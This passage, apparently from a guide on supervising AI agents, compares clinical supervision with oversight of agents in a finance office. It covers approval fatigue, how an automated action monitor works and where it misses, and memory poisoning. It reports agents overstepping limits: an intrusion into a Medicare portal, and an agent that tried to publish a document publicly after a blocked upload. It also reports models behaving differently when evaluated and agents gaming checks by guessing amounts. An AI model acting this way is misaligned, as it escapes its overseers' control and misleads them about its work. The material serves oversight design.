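| Routine oversight | The supervisor monitors the trainee's work in ways planned beforehand | A clerk checks 20 random lines in every batch |
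| Responsive oversight | A concern leads the supervisor to double-check the work or add to it | One wrong amount in the sample leads the clerk to check every invoice from that supplier |
| Backstage oversight | The supervisor checks on the work without the trainee being directly aware of it | The manager compares the payment records with the agent's report |
| Direct patient care | The situation exceeds the trainee's competence, so the supervisor treats the patient | The clerk enters the poor scans by hand |

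A supervisor who reads a patient's test results in her office is doing backstage oversight. This may spare the trainee some of the loss of autonomy that residents in Finn's trial felt when a senior doctor joined their rounds, but the trainee learns nothing from the check unless the supervisor mentions it later.

Most monitoring of agents relies on records that the software keeps without telling the agent who will read them. These records can be more informative than a special test. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models could tell they were being evaluated or adapted their behaviour to the evaluation. But records help only if someone reads them. OpenAI held evidence of its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal for weeks before a review found it.

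Kennedy and colleagues' qualitative study describes what supervisors do, so it can't show which kind of oversight prevents the most harm. In a review of the evidence on clinical oversight, Shaw and Woodhouse found few high-quality studies that measured the outcomes of different methods.

### How developers oversee their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes interviews held in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used programming agents at work. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits on what it could do, agreeing on a plan with it and splitting the task into small pieces.

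The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. A few glanced at its log, and some took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Correcting an agent mid-run often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The researchers suspect that live monitoring seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small and finished quickly.

The developers talked most about reviewing the finished result. They found this hard because there was a lot of code and they hadn't written it. After each correction they felt they had to read everything again, in case the agent had changed something else. A list of all changes since the last accepted version would shorten this rereading, provided the software produces the list and not the agent.

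To save time, the developers used four shortcuts. The right-hand columns apply them to invoices.

| Developers' shortcut | Equivalent for the invoices | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the agreed plan as a record of what the agent did | Approving the batch because the matching rules look sensible | The agent departs from the rules |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Accepting the table because the items add up | An error leaves the sums intact, such as a wrong supplier |
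| Skimming results, explanations and summaries | Scrolling through 400 amounts | The wrong amount looks ordinary |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Accepting its tax treatment of a foreign invoice | The reviewer can't recognise a mistake |

One developer released a feature in a programming language that was new to them, after reviewing every line and thinking it "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and trusted the result more when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the result is right, but two agents may make the same mistake, particularly if they run on the same model.

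Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That seems fair, though a shortcut that is good enough for a prototype may be too risky for a payment. We can't tell from the interviews how many errors the shortcuts let through, because nobody measured the developers' reviews. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company. All 17 had enough experience to know that agents make mistakes, so other users may check less.

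Clinicians expect the same kind of extra work. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany. The interviewees hoped that agents would relieve them of routine administration, but expected new duties in monitoring, verification and handling exceptions. Their answers were mostly predictions rather than accounts of working with agents.

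### Approving out of habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a careful reader will approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 are harmless. But other figures suggest that users tired of the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them, and 62 per cent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

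To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was about. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. None of these commands could run. The company gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that decides whether an action may proceed.

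| | Dangerous commands blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit may explain the drop, but testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so regular breaks alone would not have prevented most of the mistaken approvals.

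A second approver who rarely rejects commands adds little protection. The testers blocked only 6 commands that the automated check let through, so requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, barely more than the check alone.

These results come from the company that sells the product. The testers were also working on someone else's code in an environment set up for the study, and might have been more careful with their own files. The test shows how badly routine approval can fail, but 13.6 per cent is not a reliable estimate for a finance manager who approves 20 payments from her own company's account.

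### Alarm fatigue in clinical work

Hospital staff hear so many harmless alarms from bedside monitors that they may respond slowly to a serious one. Pop-up warnings in prescribing software resemble an agent's permission requests more closely, because a busy person can click once and continue.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians in the United States responded to alerts and reminders. Clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Seeing more patients had no clear effect, and the response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The study was observational, and ignoring a reminder may be the right decision for a particular patient.

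If this carries over to agents, the manager should worry less about how long she works than about how many requests reach her at once and how many are repeats. If an agent has the same question about a supplier's delivery charge on 30 invoices, and she has agreed to this approach, it should ask once and apply her answer to all 30.

### Does overseeing AI systems make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that habitual approval is part of a larger problem, and that overseeing AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires. It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The better a machine works, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state, so they are poorly prepared to take over when a rare failure occurs.

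The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could reward confident summaries over accurate ones, making mistakes even harder for the next reviewers to spot.

Some of the paper's evidence is indirect. For example, it cites an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is different from supervising an agent. The paper also relies on the interviews with developers described above, and Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent. Long use of agents may plausibly erode the skill of supervising them, but testing this would require measuring the same supervisors over months.

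One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a long plan. Experienced users of Claude Code do interrupt it more often, but that doesn't show that they catch more mistakes.

### Remedies for inattentive review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists many remedies but doesn't test them. The table gives some of them, adapted to the finance office, with the evidence for each.

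| Remedy | In the finance office | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Let software do checks that need no judgement | A program compares every bank account with the supplier file | Anthropic's automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did |
| Record your own view first | The clerk types the amount from a poor scan before seeing the agent's figure | Experimental support from decisions made with AI advice |
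| Review related actions together | The manager approves one list of changes instead of 50 separate requests | Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, though a plan may simply give them more to disagree with |
| Take breaks and rotate tasks | No clerk reviews scans for more than an hour | Testers caught less in long sessions, but nobody tested whether a break helped |
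| Keep practising the task | The clerk enters 20 invoices by hand each month | Plausible from research on automation |
| Separate reviewing from production targets | The reviewer has no quota for payments | An argument about incentives |

The second row comes from an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which people had to think before accepting an AI system's advice, for instance by deciding first. This reduced overreliance compared with just explaining the advice, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A manager who chooses a review screen by asking her clerks which they like best may therefore get one that does less to prevent overreliance.

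Entering 20 invoices by hand each month keeps the clerk's skills fresh and also gives the manager a sample of correct entries that doesn't depend on the agent.

She can also measure the clerk's attention by planting errors. Suppose she changes 20 amounts in the clerk's copy of the table, and the clerk finds 12 of them. The clerk's detection rate, d in the earlier cost comparison, is then about 60 per cent. If the clerk also finds 6 real errors, and real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the table held about 6 / 0.6 = 10 real errors, so about 4 remain. The estimate is rough because she planted only 20 errors. The true detection rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent, which would leave between 2 and 9 real errors. She must restore the correct amounts before anyone pays them.

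The manager can test the agent the same way, by listing an invoice that isn't in the folder and seeing whether the agent reports it missing or makes up an entry for it.

The paper acknowledges that planted errors and records of review time are also a way of watching employees. If the manager uses the results to rate her clerks, they may start rejecting good payments to look vigilant.

### Automated monitoring of an agent's actions

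Since August 2026, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. Anthropic describes how it works:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later.
2. For everything else, a language model makes a quick decision on whether to block the action. When in doubt, it blocks.
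3. If the quick decision is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning at length, and makes the final decision.
4. If the action stays blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions in order, so it can evaluate each step in light of earlier ones. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the checking model evaluates what the program would do. When a subagent returns its work, the checking model reviews all the subagent's actions and attaches a warning if it finds a problem.

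The checking model is not given the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. When Anthropic included both, the model got worse at judging cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted. When the user's messages were removed as well, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This is one of the few direct tests of whether a monitor should read an agent's account of its own work, and the results favour judging the actions instead.

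The company measured the check on real actions by its own employees' agents and on simulated data leaks.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Simulated data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the second, longer look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions overreach. The quick decision alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one of the 10. Adding the longer look cuts the false alarms to about 40 but lets roughly one more overreaching action through. This is worthwhile only if that action does less harm than the 810 needless interruptions avoided, which it would not if it emptied the company's account. The 17 per cent miss rate is also uncertain. It rests on only 52 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to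 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. A finance manager who writes "sort out this supplier's account" also makes it hard for a monitor to tell which actions are authorised. A precise brief therefore helps whoever checks the work as well as the agent.

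An agent's final report can look fine even when one of its actions was dangerous. In one case, an agent at Anthropic failed to upload a document to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public website. A check blocked the attempt, but if it hadn't, the agent could truthfully have reported that it had shared the document.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its figures come from programming, so an agent that handles invoices would need its own test, including cases of false payments and altered bank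 accounts.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
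- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which deals with regulated products. Annex III doesn't list paying a company's suppliers, so Article 14 would probably not apply to the invoice agent.

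Anthropic's testers could reject every dangerous command but approved most of them, so having a reject button is little evidence that oversight works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* criticises governance frameworks for containing little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules expect at each decision. A company preparing for 2027 could test this by planting errors in the system's output and counting how many its overseers catch.

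## Giving feedback that improves later work

A clerk who finds an invented amount in the invoice table can correct that line in a minute. Stopping the extraction subagent from inventing another one next month takes more work, because someone has to describe the mistake in a way the agent can use and put the correction where the agent will read it on its next run.

### What a usable comment contains

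Clinical teachers have studied such comments since at least 1983, when the physician Jack Ende published an essay on feedback in clinical training. *Curated Collections for Educators*, a guide to eight key papers, credits him with first using the word "feedback" for telling medical learners how they performed so that they do better next time. According to *Common models and approaches for the clinical educator to plan effective feedback*, he defined it as information that describes a trainee's performance in an activity and is meant to guide later performance in the same or a related one. A mark of six out of ten isn't feedback in this sense, because it doesn't describe what the trainee did.

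Later authors add that feedback should be specific, timely, based on observed behaviour and possible to act on. Lefroy, Watling and colleagues (2015), in *Guidelines*, sorted such advice into do's, don'ts and don't knows. They agreed on it by discussing their teaching experience and the research they knew, without a systematic review, so it is closer to expert opinion than to a tested method.

One common obstacle, according to *Optimising feedback provision and literacy in medical training*, is that supervisors often haven't seen the trainee's work themselves.

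Suppose the manager writes, "Some amounts were wrong again. Please be more careful with the scans." The agent can't tell which amounts she means or what being careful involves. It might set aside a hundred scans that it could read well. A better comment has four parts.

| Part | Better comment |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | "The total on invoice 147 is unreadable. You entered 1,280, which was the total on this supplier's previous invoice." |
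| The standard it missed | "The brief tells you to set aside any amount you can't read." |
| The change wanted | "Leave the amount blank and list the invoice as an exception, with the reason 'unreadable total'. Do this for every supplier." |
| How she will check | "I will run you on some old scans, including unreadable ones, and compare your entries with a clerk's." |

The words "for every supplier" tell the agent how far the correction reaches.

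A clinical teacher may hold back the answer so that a trainee learns by working it out, which is part of Proctor's formative function. An agent that forgets the session won't retain what it learns this way, so the manager may as well state the fix.

### How much the form matters

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much each extra piece of information helps. They took a model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had another model plant one error in each. One error removed a condition from a database command, so the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones.

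Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without a comment. The table shows how often they fixed the planted error. The two middle rows come from a smaller set of 400 altered answers.

| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

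The larger model found most of the errors on its own, but telling it the fix still cut the share it missed from about 14 to 4 per cent. This helped the smaller model far more. The models gave single answers rather than working through long agent runs, and the feedback was always correct. A manager who is unsure of the fix would do better to describe the error than to guess at a fix.

The same experiment shows why a comment should specify what to check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the 205 cases in which Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error only when it had the comment, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two versions was better. It chose the corrected version only 54.6 per cent of the time. But when the same model was given a description of the fix and asked whether a revision contained it, its answers agreed closely with those of human annotators. A manager who uses a second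 model as a checker should therefore ask it, for example, whether the agent left the unreadable totals blank, rather than whether the new table is better.

### How well therapists judge their own results

A delegator can comment only on faults that someone notices, and professional judgement may not be enough to notice them. Therapists, for example, see their patients for weeks or months and can still misjudge who is getting worse.

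de Jong, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, describe a study by Hannan and colleagues (2005), who asked clinicians which of their patients were likely to deteriorate. The clinicians named 3 of 550. By the end of therapy, 40 had deteriorated. Even if all three predictions were right, the clinicians missed at least 37 of the 40, although the usual rate of deterioration at their practice was known.

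Experience alone doesn't seem to reliably improve therapists' results. Goldberg and colleagues (2016) followed 170 therapists and 6,591 patients, with almost five years of data per therapist on average. Patients improved very slightly less as their therapists gained experience, although fewer left treatment early and some therapists got better. The study shows that a therapist can treat patients for years without achieving better results, but it can't show that a lack of feedback caused the decline.

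### What regular progress feedback adds

Many clinics now ask patients to fill in a standard questionnaire, often at every session, and show the therapist the results. More advanced systems compare each patient's progress with the typical progress of earlier patients and send a warning if the symptoms are much worse than expected. Some also offer the therapist tools such as extra questionnaires and instructions for dealing with poor progress.

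Researchers express the benefit as d, the difference in average results between patients with and without feedback, in standard deviations. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* cites an early meta-analysis of three studies that found an effect of 0.39, and a later one of 12 studies that found an effect of 0.10, which had disappeared by follow-up. The most comprehensive meta-analysis that de Jong and colleagues review combined 58 studies and found an effect of 0.15. If results follow a bell curve, this means the average patient with feedback does better than about 56 per cent of patients without it, compared with 50 per cent if feedback had no effect.

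For patients who were not progressing as expected, the effect in the 58 studies was barely larger, at 0.17. Meta-analyses of feedback combined with support tools found effects of 0.35 to 0.49 in this group. In one trial, warnings improved these patients' results, but the therapists had also learned with their supervisors how to deal with obstacles. Other studies found no benefit from warnings alone and suggest that such warnings can demoralise therapists who don't know what to do next.

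Results can be equally mixed within a single trial. *Feedback versus no feedback in improving patient outcome in group psychotherapy* describes a trial in which 61 women with eating disorders received guided self-care with or without personal feedback. The feedback significantly affected how much they restricted their food, but not how many dropped out.

Many trials were too small to detect such modest effects, and few recorded whether therapists used the feedback. The feedback seems to help most with mild and moderate problems. Some studies found no effect or possible harm among patients with severe mood disorders or those hospitalized for personality disorders.

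Recording the result of every batch of invoices is the easy part of this method, and it means the manager doesn't have to rely on her impression of how the agent is doing. The therapy trials suggest adding a next step to each warning. If the warning is only "Error rate up to 4 per cent", she has to find the cause herself. A more useful warning would be "11 of the 16 errors are on scans from one supplier; open these first".

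### Self-review and feedback from outside

An agent can also review its own work, which saves the delegator's time. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside information and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Models have improved since then. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that both self-correction and correction with outside sources raised scores, though the gains from outside sources were more consistent.

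Experiments with programming agents suggest that the result depends on the source of the feedback. In *ExecCritic* (2026), an agent wrote a repair, ran tests on it and tried again. The tests came from the same model, a stronger model, or the benchmark, whose tests a correct repair must pass.

| Source of feedback | GPT-5.6 on SWE-bench Pro | Qwen-3.5-35B on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.6% | 61.2% |
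| Tests by the same model | 62.3% | 57.3% |
| Tests by GPT-5.6 | – | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests | 73.4% | 69.4% |

GPT-5.6 gained almost nothing from its own tests, although the benchmark's tests show it could have repaired many more programs with better information. The Qwen agent did worse with its own tests than with none, probably because faulty tests led it to change correct code.

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) used 129 tasks reconstructed from real requests to programming agents to test more detailed comments. An AI judge scored each result on 11 criteria, and other agents turned the faults into repair instructions. After one revision, the average score rose by 10.05 points out of 100 across 19 combinations of model and agent software. Agents that were only given the original request again improved less, so the extra attempt doesn't explain the whole improvement.

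Scores rose on average, but many tasks did not improve. In the 18 combinations for which Shi and colleagues give counts, about 68 per cent of the tasks scored higher after the revision and about 20 per cent scored lower. Some of these drops may be noise, because the judge's scores agreed only weakly with the human reference scores. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.17, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between two human reviewers was also low, at 0.34.

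For weak models, starting again can work better than giving feedback on a failed attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small code models did better by starting afresh than by repairing a failed attempt, and that feedback on the failure made the smallest ones perform worse. This fits the earlier finding that models tend to repeat errors already in their text. If the extraction subagent keeps misreading an invoice, the manager can put the correction in the brief and start a new session without the failed attempts.

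### Where a correction can go

A correction improves later work only if it outlasts the session in which it was made. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that corrections a model makes in words are confined to a single session, whereas training can build them into the model. A delegator can also preserve a correction without training the model, by storing it as a rule or changing the software.

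| Place | How long the correction lasts | Which agents it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The current session | Until the session ends or the text drops out of it | The agent in that session |
| A stored instruction or memory | Until someone changes or deletes it | Every agent that loads it, though some may not follow it |
| A tool or test | Until someone changes the software | Every agent that has to use it, including those that ignore instructions |
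| The model's training | As long as that version of the model is in use | All agents that run on that version, including other users' |

Most delegators can't retrain a model, and the developer's next version may behave differently anyway. The manager can use the other three methods to deal with the invented amounts. She tells the agent in the current session to redo invoice 147, adds a standing instruction about unreadable totals, and uses a program to keep the worst scans from reaching the agent.

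The program is the most reliable of the three, but also the least flexible. If it blocks every image below a certain quality, it will send a clerk some invoices that the agent could have read. A clear rule with serious consequences, such as comparing bank accounts, belongs in the program. A rule that needs judgement, such as when a delivery charge is reasonable, works better as an instruction with a few examples.

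*Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping guidance for agents in files with a version history. One file holds the team's best practices, and a separate record preserves each answer that a person gives to an agent's question. The proposal is not an experiment, but a version history would let a manager who sees errors rise in September look up which instruction changed in August.

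### When stored corrections help and when they harm

A stored correction affects every later run that loads it, so a wrong one can do more damage than a wrong comment in a chat. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested an agent on 30 tasks in simulated everyday applications. It completed 23 per cent without written advice, 40 per cent with correct advice and 20 per cent with wrong advice. Correct advice therefore added about five completed tasks, while wrong advice reduced the total by about one, a difference that could be chance.

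They also studied agents that write their own advice from records of earlier work. One version stored the advice for later tasks. The other kept only the records, wrote new advice when a task needed it, and discarded it afterwards.

| Model and test | Success with stored advice | Success with discarded advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, simulated household | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
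| Qwen3-Coder-Next, simulated household | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest a reason. An agent acts on a bad rule, the software records those actions, and the agent later derives the same rule from the record. Deleting the rule doesn't remove the records it influenced. They found patterns consistent with this loop but didn't prove that it caused the losses.

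Reviewing the advice before storing it helped in one case, where GPT-5.5 screened each new rule and success on the shopping test rose from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But permanently adding the screened rules to the version that otherwise discards its advice lowered success from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. Advice that passes review can evidently still be wrong for a particular task.

These results are about lessons agents draw for themselves. A manager's correction is more like the correct advice in the first test, if she has checked it against the invoice.

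Wrong facts in an agent's memory also cause errors. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted values in the memory of an agent that answered questions about long conversations that included images. At the end of the conversation, 80 per cent of the distortions were still there. The distortions raised the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97 per cent of those wrong answers quoted the distorted record.

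Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or the original images still supported the right answer. The manager can limit this damage by storing each correction with a link to the invoice behind it. A note that reads "supplier 31 always charges 19 per cent tax" is much safer if the agent can open the invoice and see that the rate applied to only one product.

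### Corrections that contradict each other

Over a year, a manager may write dozens of corrections, each sensible on its own. In March she tells the agent to accept delivery charges that are missing from the order. In June, after the auditor complains, she tells it to set aside every invoice more than 2 per cent above the order. An invoice with a 3 per cent delivery charge now falls under both rules. The agent may pay it on one run and set it aside on the next, depending on which rule it finds or follows.

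Agents with a large memory usually search it for entries that resemble the current task. *KEEPER* (2026) cites research showing that such searches can overlook contradictions, and that agents sometimes rely on outdated memories. It also describes how a false claim can survive when a model repeatedly rewrites its own memory. Asking the agent to tidy its instructions may therefore leave a mistake in place.

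The manager can prevent much of this by replacing old rules instead of adding new ones. In June she could rewrite the March rule to read: "Accept a missing delivery charge if the total is no more than 2 per cent above the order. Otherwise set the invoice aside." She should record the date and the reason, and test the new wording on old invoices that the March rule covered. If several people can correct the agent, one of them should be responsible for the file.

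### Agreement without change

An agent often agrees with a correction, but its agreement is weak evidence of what it will do next. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models act on feedback under almost ideal conditions. A model tried to solve a problem, and a second model that had the correct answer explained what was wrong without revealing the answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times.

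Detailed feedback helped models a great deal. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3 per cent with detailed feedback, compared with 46.6 per cent when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Every model still fell short of what it could have achieved by using all the feedback, and most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options even after repeated correction.

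Jiang and colleagues examined the problems that the strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, never solved. Most of these failures occurred because the model didn't act on clear and accurate feedback. Overconfidence and unfamiliar subject matter didn't explain this. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may respond better, but this is a good reason to limit the number of feedback rounds. If two clear comments haven't changed the agent's entries, a third is less likely to help than a new session, a different tool or a clerk.

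The manager can find out whether a correction worked only by checking new work. The rarer the fault was, the more work she needs to check, by the same arithmetic as for a record without failures. If the agent used to invent an amount on one unreadable scan in three, ten unreadable scans in a row without an invented amount are good evidence of a change. If it used to invent one on every twentieth scan on average, she needs 59 in a row.

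She should also run the same set of old scans with and without the new instruction, rather than compare one batch with the next. People tend to give feedback after an unusually bad batch, and the next batch will probably be better even if the agent ignores the feedback.

### Passing the check while the fault remains

Feedback can also make the work worse. If the manager complains that 40 exceptions are too many, the agent can reduce the number by reading the scans better or by guessing the amounts, and her report will show fewer exceptions in both cases.

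Programming has many examples of work that passes a test but is still wrong. Hassan and colleagues cite a study in which 29.6 per cent of repairs that appeared successful were incorrect or broke something else. In another study they cite, a manual audit lowered the share of problems counted as solved by GPT-4 from 12.47 to 3.97 per cent. These systems are older, and the figures don't show that any agent was trying to deceive its checker, since a weak test can let superficial repairs through regardless of what produced them.

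A partial repair can look like progress. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, feedback led an agent running on MiniMax-M3 to add missing functions to an online shop's server. But the customer pages still sent their requests to the wrong places, so the shop didn't work. A test order would have revealed this fault, which a count of the new functions would have missed.

Scores are also less convincing when researchers use the same measure to give feedback and to judge the result. Shi and colleagues used one set of criteria for both, so agents may have learned partly to satisfy those criteria. Many psychotherapy trials have a similar weakness because the questionnaire used for feedback was often also the main measure of recovery. Patients who repeatedly see their scores may start to answer differently without feeling better.

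This is a problem for the four-part comment, because the comment tells the agent how the manager will check the change. An agent told that she will reopen invoice 147 can correct only that invoice. She can avoid this by describing the kind of check without naming the invoices she will use, and by keeping the clerk's answers where the agent can't read them. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the checking program.

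It also helps to track a second measure that gets worse when the agent takes the shortcut. The manager could count the exceptions and also check how many of the agent's amounts match the clerk's entries on a hidden sample of poor scans. If the exceptions fall from 40 to 5 and the matches fall as well, the agent has started guessing.

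## Supervising many agents, and agents that supervise agents

The finance manager can brief, check and correct one orchestrator with three subagents. The company can also give her agents for travel expenses, tax returns and customer reminders, and it can add far more agents than she has the attention to supervise. Span of control is the number of workers or agents that one supervisor can oversee reliably. She can extend hers by letting some agents supervise others, but then her results depend on how well those agents supervise.

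### How many agents one person can handle

Researchers who study how people control robots call the number of machines one operator can handle the fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) estimate it from the time a robot can be left alone and the time each intervention takes:

fan-out = time left alone / time per intervention + 1

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each intervention takes 4, the fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. While the manager helps one agent, the other five work, and she returns to the first just as its 20 minutes run out.

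That works only if the agents take turns. If they need help at random moments, some have to wait. The table shows what a standard queueing model predicts with the same average times.

| Agents | Time the manager spends on interventions | Time at least one agent is waiting for her | Agents working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 15% | 2.4 |
| 6 | 81% | 58% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 98% | 94% | 4.9 |

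If each intervention takes four minutes, one person can keep at most five agents busy on average, however many she starts. Going from six agents to ten keeps less than one more agent busy on average.

Switching between agents lowers the number further. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied operators who each controlled several drones, and added delays to the formula's time per intervention. Suppose the manager needs two minutes to recall what an agent was doing, and an agent waits four minutes on average before she notices it and is free to respond. The fan-out is then 20/(4 + 2 + 4) + 1 = 3. In their study, such delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators lost track of what was happening.

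Fan-out measures how many agents stay busy, not how many errors the supervisor catches. A manager who approves every request within ten seconds has a fan-out of 121. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of programming agents that wrote 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an adult reads about 5, so a manager who wants to read everything can't keep up with even one agent.

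### What people manage in practice

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers experienced in running several programming agents at once. Eight usually ran three sessions. The most sessions each had supervised at once ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who had given small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers often didn't notice when an agent needed their input, and returned to a session to find it waiting for an answer. One developer let agents work on overlapping parts of a project and spent more time reconciling their changes than the parallel work had saved.

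The researchers then built a dashboard that plans which tasks can run in parallel, summarises each agent's progress and flags agents that need an answer. Sixteen other developers had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with the dashboard and 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it.

| | Without dashboard | With dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
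| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The dashboard helped developers keep more agents going, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. They didn't have to review or merge the code, so the study can't show whether they caught fewer errors with three agents than with two. Most of the developers were fairly new to parallel work, and some of the tasks depended on each other, which limited how many agents were useful.

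Medicine has better evidence on errors. In the United States, one anaesthesiologist often supervises several operations at once, with a nurse anaesthetist or a resident in each room. Burns and colleagues (2022) analysed 578,815 patients at 23 hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, 5.06 per cent died or had a serious complication when the anaesthesiologist covered between one and two operations on average, compared with 5.75 per cent when the average was between three and four. Hospitals did not assign the workload at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. These supervisors also had a trained colleague in every room who could recognise a developing problem and call them, whereas an agent may not notice that it needs help.

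The fan-out formula suggests how the manager could supervise more agents without checking less. She could write clearer briefs so that each agent can work alone for longer, have agents attach the relevant documents to their questions so that she can answer faster, and stagger their starts so that two agents are less likely to need her at once. To find her limit, she can plant errors in the work while she supervises two, three and four agents, and stop adding agents when she starts to miss more of the errors.

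### One wrong amount in four structures

When agents supervise other agents, the way the company arranges them affects which errors get through. Suppose the company has a standing order with a supplier for 5,000 a month, but in July the supplier delivered less and charged only 2,300. The scan of the July invoice is poor, and the extraction subagent enters 5,000, the total from the June invoice. That amount matches the standing order, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

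| Structure | What happens to the invoice | What could stop the error |
|---|---|---|
| A chain, in which each agent passes its result to the next | The matching subagent reports an exact match, and the payment subagent drafts 5,000 | A later agent opens the scan |
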